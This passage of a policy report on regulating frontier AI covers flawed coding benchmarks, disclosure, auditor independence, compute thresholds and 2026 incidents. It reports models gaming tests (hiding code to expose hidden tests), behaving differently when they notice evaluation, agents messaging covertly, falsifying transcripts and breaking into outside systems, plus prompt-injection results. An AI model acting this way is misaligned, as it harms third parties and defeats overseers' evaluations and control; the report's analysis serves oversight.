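| Audit | Did the company do what it promised? | Outsiders inspect documents and systems | Limited access, an auditor who depends on the client |
| Developer's report | What does the company know and claim? | The company's staff write it | Omissions |

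### Capability tests with faulty marking

The best-documented failures are in coding tests. OpenAI tracks progress in coding under its Preparedness Framework, so a bad test can distort a safety decision. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the industry's standard coding test, has 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a description of a fault and writes a repair, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI published this version of SWE-bench in 2024, after three experts had separately reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove the bad ones.

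Screening left many flawed problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features it left out.

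About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are faulty, so a perfect programmer who worked only from the descriptions might score about 84%. The best model had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. The limits of the test might explain this slowdown, so a legislator could have been wrong to take it as a sign that AI was stalling.

Leaked answers have the opposite effect and raise scores. OpenAI found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, so the training data must have included them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Nobody can tell from a score how far these two errors cancel out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

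OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for a coding benchmark with broken tasks, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are also broken. Some of the tests are so lenient that an incomplete repair passes. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a government would have had trouble telling how much of that rise reflected better coding ability.

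OpenAI has a stake in how people measure its models, and a company loses little by retiring a test that its models have nearly mastered. But OpenAI was criticising a benchmark it had built and then its own advice, which makes the findings more credible. It now favours tasks that experts write privately, which keeps the answers out of training data but makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty tasks. A government could reduce this problem by giving its own technical staff access to the tasks.

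### Models that cheat or notice the test

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into a different problem, cheating, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the answer.

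| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. If a law imposed extra duties on models with a time horizon above 40 hours, a working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under the standard method and covered under the other two. The right method depends on the law's purpose. Cheating should count as failure if a regulator wants to know whether a model can do an engineer's job, but if it worries that a model could break out of a secure environment, skill at cheating is part of the danger.

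METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, so the outside judgement depended partly on the developer's numbers.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, studied this with OpenAI. In one experimental training run, the models' awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Suppose a model breaks a rule 10% of the time in ordinary use but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised 2% of tests, evaluators would measure a rate of 9.8%. At 20.6%, they would measure 7.9%, which is still a useful warning. At 90%, they would measure 1%, and the model would look nearly harmless.

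Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosing a test's results doesn't help if the model has gamed the test. Rost bases this on his own ratings of six ways of governing AI and presents it as a hypothesis. Disclosure would still help if it covered more than scores. For instance, a developer could report how often its model mentioned being tested, though this would miss cases where the model noticed the test but didn't mention it.

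METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since OpenAI had detected and shared it. METR would worry more if later models suddenly looked much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since looked well behaved in tests by Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, which measured how often models exploit scoring loopholes in 25 scenarios. *Моделі OpenAI й Anthropic рідше обходять систему оцінювання*, a UA.News article relaying TechCrunch's reporting, gives a rate of 0.8% for Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI may have fixed the problem, but Gray Swan used different tasks from METR's, and a low rate alone can't show whether a model has stopped exploiting loopholes or is hiding it better.

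### Attacks, trials and records of use

Gray Swan also tests safeguards, including defences against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a 94.3% probability of being compromised across 15 attacks, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google had the best result on this measure, but another of its models had the worst on loopholes, so a single safety score would hide weaknesses that governments need to know about.

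A gap that large is informative, but even a low success rate can add up over many attempts. An attacker with a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A safeguard test is therefore most useful when the testers report how many attempts they made and how skilled they were. It is good evidence for comparing two products, but much weaker evidence that a product will withstand a determined attacker for a year.

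Trials with people avoid some of these problems because researchers watch what users achieve. But they take months, as the trial of biology novices did. They are therefore better suited to slower decisions, such as whether a health service should buy AI software for every ward, than to a decision about next month's release.

Usage data can show which dangers are common. A developer can remove names, sort conversations into categories and publish the totals. A health ministry could learn from these how often patients ask a chatbot about doses, but not how many of them then took the wrong one. When people download a model and run it themselves, the developer does not see their conversations.

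### What companies choose to disclose

Companies publish very little information about their foundation models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, each a specific piece of information that a company either discloses or doesn't. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computation used for training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

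The 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable, because only nine indicators stayed the same. Another 55 are new, and the rest were revised, often to be stricter. A company that disclosed exactly what it had the year before could have lost points. The index also added companies such as xAI. But part of the fall in scores does reflect less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computation and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Only seven of the 23 companies that Wan and colleagues contacted agreed to file a report, half as many as in 2024, and the researchers had to collect the information on six others themselves.

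People who favour transparency, including Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and Sayash Kapoor, created the index and chose what it counts. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) notes that a score measures what a company discloses, not how good its model is. Nor does a score show that the disclosures are true. This edition, which Exame still reported as the current one in October 2026, covers flagship models as of May 2025, so it can't show whether SB 53 has made any difference.

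It is still useful for deciding what a disclosure rule should require. Most companies publish test results, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. None adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests, which would have exposed the leaked coding answers. A legislature could require developers to report this overlap for any score they cite to a regulator. Companies are unlikely to do so voluntarily, since Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve transparency on many of these topics.

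### The evidence that reaches regulators

Companies also send arguments directly to government. When a US agency proposes a rule, anyone can submit a written comment, and the agency must consider the comments before finalizing the rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. The study used an AI model to extract the citations and checked the results against documents that people had labelled.

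| Commenter | Citations, compared with a business comment of the same length | Citations to research articles, compared in the same way | Share of cited research that was the commenter's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 | 15.6% |
| University | 2.4 | About 8 | 40.3% |
| Civil society group | 2.3 | 3.4 | 13.7% |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 | 15.6% |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.6% |
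| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | Not reported |

Businesses cited less than every group except individuals, and mostly cited websites. Preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, made up 41.9% of all citations to research. The raw shares varied by type of commenter, but Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference once they allowed for comment length and differences between organisations. Of the 921 distinct preprints, 43.5% later passed peer review. Many of the others were too recent to have had the chance, so this doesn't mean that most were unsound. But agencies still receive a lot of research that no independent reviewer has checked.

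More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited their own organisation's work at least once. Just 38 of them (13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations) accounted for 54.8% of all self-citations. Universities cited their own research most often in the figures Tran and colleagues report, although they write in their discussion that businesses did. Preprints made up 64.1% of businesses' citations to their own research, against 38.5% for universities.

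The study is good evidence against the theory that companies influence regulators by overwhelming them with technical papers, but it doesn't show that industry has little influence. A developer that describes its own unpublished test results may give an agency facts that nobody else has without citing anything. Tran and colleagues also left out reports that commenters attached as supplements, didn't examine what each citation was for, and couldn't measure whether any comment changed a rule. They note that companies have large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony, and they cite earlier research that found well-resourced businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules in other fields.

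Calling the low citation rate "clear evidence" that businesses act as advocates goes further than the data supports, since a firm may simply be describing its own experience. An agency could learn more by asking commenters who make factual claims about their own models to submit the supporting data, in confidence if necessary.

### Access and protection for outside testers

Outsiders can already test an open-weight model without permission. METR's *Featured Research* labels its evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model families, "No company involvement", and most of its work on American models "Partnership". Anyone with an account can also test a closed model, but only in the form the developer sells.

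For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without safeguards, and the model's unedited written reasoning. Evaluators used to get less access. An earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, quotes an assessment of GPT-4 whose testers still needed the final version and a chance to fine-tune it to judge its risks reliably.

In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published text. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The same approval process could still suppress an important finding in a future evaluation. A law could let developers remove trade secrets but not conclusions, and require them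 to tell the regulator what they removed.

Some evidence suggests that deeper access makes outside assessments more useful. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more confidential information and editorial independence than before. METR judged that AI agents working inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which they would run without the company's permission, but not ones that would be hard to shut down. It expected the danger to grow within months. The July break-in at Hugging Face came out of a test and differed somewhat from what METR had described, but the report was a better warning than most public evidence at the time.

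Independent researchers without such an arrangement need the safe harbour that Bommasani and colleagues recommend, because testing a safeguard means trying to break it, which a company's terms of use may forbid. A workable safe harbour would need conditions, such as requiring researchers to avoid other people's data and to give the developer time to fix a dangerous flaw before they publish it. Companies can offer this protection voluntarily, and the Transparency Index now covers whether they do. A statute would be stronger because a company couldn't withdraw the protection after an embarrassing result.

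### Who pays the auditor

Audits can show whether a company followed its own rules, which tests can't. Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028. California has new laws on independent verification (SB 813) and an auditor register (AB 1405). A register helps customers and officials find out who is doing the audits, but it proves competence only if the state checks auditors' competence before admitting them. Annual audits are also better suited to a company's procedures than to its models, because major models can come out more than once a year. OpenAI alone released several in 2026.

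In finance, companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for selling it other services. Andersen approved accounts that greatly overstated Enron's profits, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors, and created a public board to inspect audit firms, though companies still pay their auditors.

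Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a more radical change in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own environmental auditors, who routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. Judging an AI company's precautions is much harder than measuring smoke, but an auditor hired by the company faces the same temptation to report favourably.

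Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would still choose and pay their verifiers. A national strategy could go further by charging developers a levy and having the regulator assign a verifier from the licensed list. The main difficulty is the limited supply of evaluators. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that the organisation measures some models late and skips others because its capacity is limited. With only a few qualified evaluators, random assignment might give a developer one that lacks the right expertise or works for a competitor.

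Evaluators can also depend on companies for things other than money. An evaluator that relies on a company for early access may fear losing it next time, and METR said in an earlier post that companies had also provided computing credits. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the conclusions, but it developed 12 new safety tests with Nvidia. The connection doesn't seem to have made Gray Swan lenient in that case, since it also published the poor result for Nvidia's model.

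Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with continuing access to its systems, would see much more than visiting evaluators. METR argues that traditional pre-release evaluations can't establish whether a model has learned to evade the company's monitoring, because that requires deep access to internal systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded outside evaluators in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

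Evaluators embedded in AI companies could become too deferential to their hosts. American regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks, but this didn't prevent the 2008 crisis, and a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors were too deferential to the banks. Embedded evaluators could be in a weaker position than bank examiners, who are public employees, because an AI company could end a voluntary arrangement whenever it liked. They would need fixed terms, regular rotation between companies, and the right to report to a regulator without their host's permission.

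## Which models and companies the rules should cover

Embedded evaluators cost money and take up engineers' time, so a government can't put them in every company that trains a model. Audits, test reports and even registration forms also take money and time, so legislators have to decide which companies each rule covers. If they choose badly, they waste effort on harmless companies or leave out a company that causes an accident.

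Legislators usually set a threshold on something measurable, such as training computation, and put extra duties on everyone above it. Bommasani and colleagues give examples from other fields. American businesses with under $500,000 in yearly revenue are exempt from some federal record-keeping duties, and the Federal Reserve supervises banks with at least $250 billion in assets more closely than smaller ones. A bank with $249 billion could do about as much damage as one with $251 billion, but a fixed number lets a supervisor sort thousands of banks without arguing about each one.

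### Five things a law could measure

Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to base a rule's scope on its purpose. A law meant to spare start-ups could use headcount or revenue. A law against misuse could use a model's results on tests of dangerous skills. A law about disruption to society could use the number of users, as the EU does in putting stricter duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there.

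Developers need a test for coverage that they can apply early, because they can't change how they collected their training data if they learn only after release that the law applies. Outsiders also need some way to check the figure used in the test. An earlier AI rule in New York let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and few visibly complied.

| Boundary | When the developer knows its figure | Can outsiders check it? | What it handles badly |
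|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Yes, if the data centre's operator reports it | Small models with strong abilities |
| Money spent on AI | When it sets its budget | Yes, from the accounts | Developers that find cheaper methods |
| Revenue | At the end of the year | Yes, from the accounts | Laboratories that sell little |
| Measured capability | During or after training | Yes, if they can run the model | Abilities that nobody has tested for |
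| Number of users | After release | For hosted models, but not for downloads | Harm during development |

Most laws on foundation models start with training compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why this suited regulators. Officials can track the scarce chips and great deal of electricity that a large training run needs. A model's abilities also grew fairly predictably with the size of the run, so governments could roughly estimate what future models could do. This works only while larger training runs remain the main source of new abilities.

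### The limits in law and in draft

| Law or draft | Limit on the model | Limit on the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, top category | 10²⁵ FLOP, but the Commission can add smaller models | None | Duties since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
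| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure set by decree | None for the safety duties | In force since January 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Very large models | Yearly AI revenue above $500 million or AI research budget above $1 billion | Draft |

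Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the three state laws share both thresholds, so companies don't have to work out three different boundaries. New York's heavier duties include a licence-like step. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement.

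Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that Illinois's revenue test combines the revenue of a company and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. Including affiliates makes it harder for a firm to avoid the rules by splitting into subsidiaries. But because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a start-up that earned $200 million in 2027 and $3 billion in 2028 would not count as large until January 2029, and it could release several models before then.

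### How fast a limit ages

If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year and legislators set a limit at ten times the size of today's largest run, a run will reach the limit in about 17 months (log 10 / log 5 ≈ 1.4 years). Setting the limit at a hundred times that size would delay this by only another 17 months.

| Yearly growth of the largest runs | Time to reach a limit 10 times higher | Time to reach a limit 100 times higher |
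|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Fivefold | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the 10²⁶ limit that the states later copied. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI's list had three models above that limit (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The EU's limit of 10²⁵ thus covered about six times as many models as the American one. The true numbers may be higher, because Epoch AI often has to estimate computation that companies don't publish.

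At fivefold annual growth, models grow tenfold every 17 months, so about 18 would exceed the American limit by October 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites unnamed analysts who expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. On either estimate, a limit that applied to a handful of models this spring would soon apply to dozens.

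Whether such broad coverage is a fault depends on the law's purpose. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) worry that covering so many models would distract a regulator with few technical staff from the systems at the frontier. They are right if the law is meant to uncover unknown risks in the newest models. But if the law targets a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, broad coverage makes sense because the two-hundredth model with that ability is about as dangerous as the first.

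A computation threshold aimed at a particular danger may need to be lowered over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. A regulator free to change the threshold would still have to decide whether it should track the most advanced models or the danger.

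Limits on cost have a similar problem. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations only if the computing cost at least $100 million, a condition added by amendment in response to critics who expected cheaper chips to bring ordinary models under the law. If a training run just above 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million and the price of computing then halved, the same run would cost $50 million and fall outside the law, though the model would be just as capable.

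### What training compute leaves out

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before it answers. It generally does better the longer it computes, so its ability depends partly on how much computation OpenAI or the customer pays for when it is used. The amount of computation used to train it stays the same however long it runs. The smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly too small for SB 1047 to cover. They also ask whether dozens or hundreds of small models working together would be any safer than one large model.

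After the main training run, OpenAI made heavy use of reinforcement learning to build o1. In this method, a model tries many solutions and the training process rewards the good ones. Such later training once took about 1% of the total computation, and by 2025 industry observers put it at 10% to 20%. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, like SB 53, counts later training towards the total, so it captures some of the computation that a count of the main run alone would miss.

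Training operations can be hard to count, however. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the main run, 0.7 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, and 0.5 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial training examples. The total is 9.7 × 10²⁵ without the examples, which exempts the model, and 1.02 × 10²⁶ with them, which brings it under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the same difficulty about runs that fail and restart, and about future models that keep learning after release. Two states with the same threshold could reach different answers, and a developer could plan its training to stay just below the threshold.

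Distillation leaves a wider gap. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers to many questions, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the computation. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set a separate limit for distilled models, at $5 million of computing. CSIS thinks concern over R1, a cheap and strong model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, probably prompted this limit. New York removed it, and CSIS sees some sense in that, because a law that names one technique misses small, powerful models made in other ways.

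Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute should not be the only test. They would use it, if at all, as an easy first filter to find developers that deserve a closer look.

### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover large developers as organisations. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the past year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science office, and it doesn't represent the government's view.

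One argument against rules that cover only individual models is that some dangers have little to do with any single model. A foreign government could steal a training method and build its own system with it. A company could fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety checks, or could quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to stop a risky project. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for instance if one is a very capable agent that lacks dangerous biology knowledge and the other is a weak model that has it.

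A company-wide rule also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. SB 53 requires a report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, but developers change their models constantly, and lawyers can dispute which changes are substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require regular reports on any new abilities and dangerous tendencies a company has found, with an extra report before any major decision. The state laws already partly take this approach, since their heavier duties cover internal governance and a company's own use of its models.

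Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Regulators supervise the bank itself because its products can become dangerous overnight if its internal controls fail. Drug regulators approve products one at a time, because a drugmaker's later actions rarely make a pill riskier once it has left the factory. A model that a developer hosts and keeps updating resembles a bank's product, but a published open-weight model is more like a pill, since its developer's later actions rarely make it riskier.

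Ball and Ramakrishnan don't want capability to decide who is covered, although it looks like a more direct test of danger. If a law applied only to developers that had found a dangerous ability in their models, a developer could avoid the law by not looking. Legislators could reduce this temptation by making every developer above a modest limit run the same tests, though a developer might still test half-heartedly.

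A month before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper appeared, Bommasani and colleagues advised against general company thresholds. Small organisations can build influential and risky models, as DeepSeek showed, while a threshold based on size alone would cover huge firms in other industries that are only trying out AI. Counting only AI spending would exclude those firms but still miss a small developer with a strong model. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this, writing that if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, "we do not have any very good answer".

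Michigan's H.B. 4668, which has not become law, would cover a company that spent over $5 million on computing for one model and over $100 million on computing for all its models in the past 12 months. CSIS reads this as an attempt to cover DeepSeek's R1, which reportedly cost about $6 million to train but depended on hundreds of earlier experiments.

### Rough limits for light duties

All these flaws matter less if the rules require little work. Casper and colleagues accept that compute and cost are poor measures of risk, but they defend using both to decide which companies must follow process rules, because such rules add little burden for a company covered by mistake. If registering a model took 100 hours of staff time, lowering a registration limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ in May 2026 would have added about 1,500 hours of work across the whole industry, less than one person's working year.

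For substantive rules, such as a ban on certain releases, Casper and colleagues want a careful comparison of costs and benefits and the ability to adjust the criteria. Even for these rules, they think compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well.

This defence of compute thresholds addresses models that a rule covers by mistake, not dangerous models that fall below the threshold. It does suggest that lighter duties can start at lower thresholds, because they burden wrongly covered models less. EU law follows this pattern, with documentation duties from roughly 10²³ FLOP and testing duties from 10²⁵. The American states apply even their lightest duties only above 10²⁶.

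### A cheap open-weight model near the frontier

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations for $6 million, partly on the answers of a larger model, and publishes its parameters under a free licence. The developer earns $80 million a year and spends $150 million on AI research, including $120 million on computing. In tests, its model finds flaws in other people's software nearly as well as the best closed models.

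| Boundary | This model or company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP (US states, South Korea) | 6 × 10²⁴ | Exempt |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU top category) | 6 × 10²⁴ | Exempt from testing duties, unless the Commission adds the model |
| Revenue above $500 million | $80 million | Exempt |
| AI research spending above $1 billion | $150 million | Exempt |
| Michigan's two spending limits | $6 million and $120 million | Covered |
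| Measured capability | Close to the best | Covered, once someone tests it |
| 10,000 registered business users (a criterion the EU may consider) | Unknown for downloaded copies | Uncertain |

Capability thresholds best fit the danger, but testing a model does little good once its parameters are public. A low compute limit could ensure that tests happen earlier. Developers using more than, say, 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model would register and test for a few dangerous skills before publishing it, and a bad result would trigger heavier duties. At a dollar per 10¹⁸ operations, a training run of that size costs $1 million, so most small firms and university groups would stay below the limit. The largest spenders could also have company-wide duties covering theft, sabotage and internal use.

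Even a low limit fails once a dangerous model can be trained for less. Ball and Ramakrishnan think strict controls on who may possess or use powerful models could then be considered, but they fear for personal liberty and doubt the controls would work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want.

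## What to require while a model is being developed

Compute thresholds and spending limits determine which developers a rule covers, but not when their duties begin. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the break-in at Hugging Face. Governments therefore have to decide whether developers should have duties before anyone outside the company can use a model.

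Governments regulate laboratories that handle dangerous germs, whether or not they sell anything, because an accident inside can reach people outside. The 2026 incidents showed that the same is true of training and testing AI agents, although they caused no known injuries. The usual objection to regulating unreleased models is that they have no customers to hurt and that researchers need room for experiments that fail. Most research does proceed on those terms, but they don't account for accidents that reach outsiders.

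### Six duties and what they reveal

| Duty | What outsiders would learn | Examples in existing law |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a large training run | Who is building a powerful model, and when | EU |
| Safety framework | Which dangers the company watches for, and when it has promised to stop | California; New York from January 2027 |
| Protection of the model's weights, another name for its parameters | How hard the model would be to steal | EU; California requires a description |
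| Rules for the company's own use | What staff and AI agents do with unreleased models | California, in a confidential summary |
| Checks during training | Whether dangerous abilities or habits are growing | EU, mainly through the code of practice |
| Channels for staff to raise concerns | What managers haven't reported | California, Connecticut |

Giving notice of a training run is the least burdensome duty and provides the least information. The regulator learns that a run is coming and whom to contact, but not how the model will turn out. A developer's safety framework gives the regulator something to ask about. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such frameworks, which typically include testing during training. Companies have also accepted in principle that duties can start before release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model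 that reaches the "critical" level needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

Internal use can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-release tests hadn't caught, so OpenAI cut off access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before letting some staff back in. The public knows about this only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

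Channels for staff to report risks help when information would otherwise stay inside a company. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes a Connecticut law that focuses on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53 protects staff who disclose a catastrophic risk, but the first signs of an accident may seem much less serious.

### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI reported that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Warnings had begun more than six weeks before the attack.

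| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a makeshift message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Staff traced a security alarm to a cybersecurity test, but on-call responders advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that someone or something had taken control of an internal software service, and took it offline |
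| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in |
| 19–21 July | A new alarm led OpenAI to the agents, and it told Hugging Face and then the public |

California's lawsuit alleges that Hugging Face alerted OpenAI to the break-in, but OpenAI says its own alarm started the inquiry. Even by its own account, OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until four days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed it.

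Different people at OpenAI had different pieces of the evidence. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, and OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signs should have prompted a faster response. A rule on who must hear about such an alarm, and who can stop a test, might have fixed this, but publishing a better safety framework would not have. OpenAI has since written such a rule, under which staff should pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

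Live monitoring might also have helped. OpenAI had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from the investigation, but there were plenty of signs for even a worse monitor to detect.

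Companies switch off some safeguards during tests to find out what a model can do at its most dangerous. Monitoring can still start before release, because it doesn't have to make the model less capable. Monitoring during training requires more care. If training penalizes whatever the monitor catches, the model may learn to hide it, and Anthropic has modified its training monitor to avoid encouraging this.

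A simpler rule could at least require developers to remove test tasks that no model has ever solved, or to watch them more closely. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR found that the agents who looked for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks. Nobody had intended to assign impossible tasks, and it can be hard to tell whether an unsolved task has a solution.

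### Three intrusions that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests, the first in April. The models had been instructed that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

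In the most serious case, Claude extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs to find the six that had affected outsiders. Until then, it had generally checked only a sample of its test transcripts after the tests had run. A random 10% sample of these runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six (1 − 0.9⁶). A duty to review tests therefore needs to cover nearly all of them, which is practical only if software reads the transcripts first.

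The newest of the three models stopped when it recognised that its target was real, and the oldest carried on. Anthropic rightly warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

### Which laws would have applied

| Case | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
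| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Report arguably due | Probably no duty for the unreleased model, possibly one for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | Probably no report due | Possible duty for models already on the market, if the harm was serious enough |
| Flawed training at Anthropic, and training pauses at both companies | No report due | No specific duty to report |

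None of these cases involved known injuries, so SB 53 would require a report only under its exception for a model that deceives its developer to get round safety controls. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, always on a small scale. This strengthens the argument that OpenAI had to report, though OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool the test's scoring, not the people guarding them. Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape, so the exception hardly fits its three cases.

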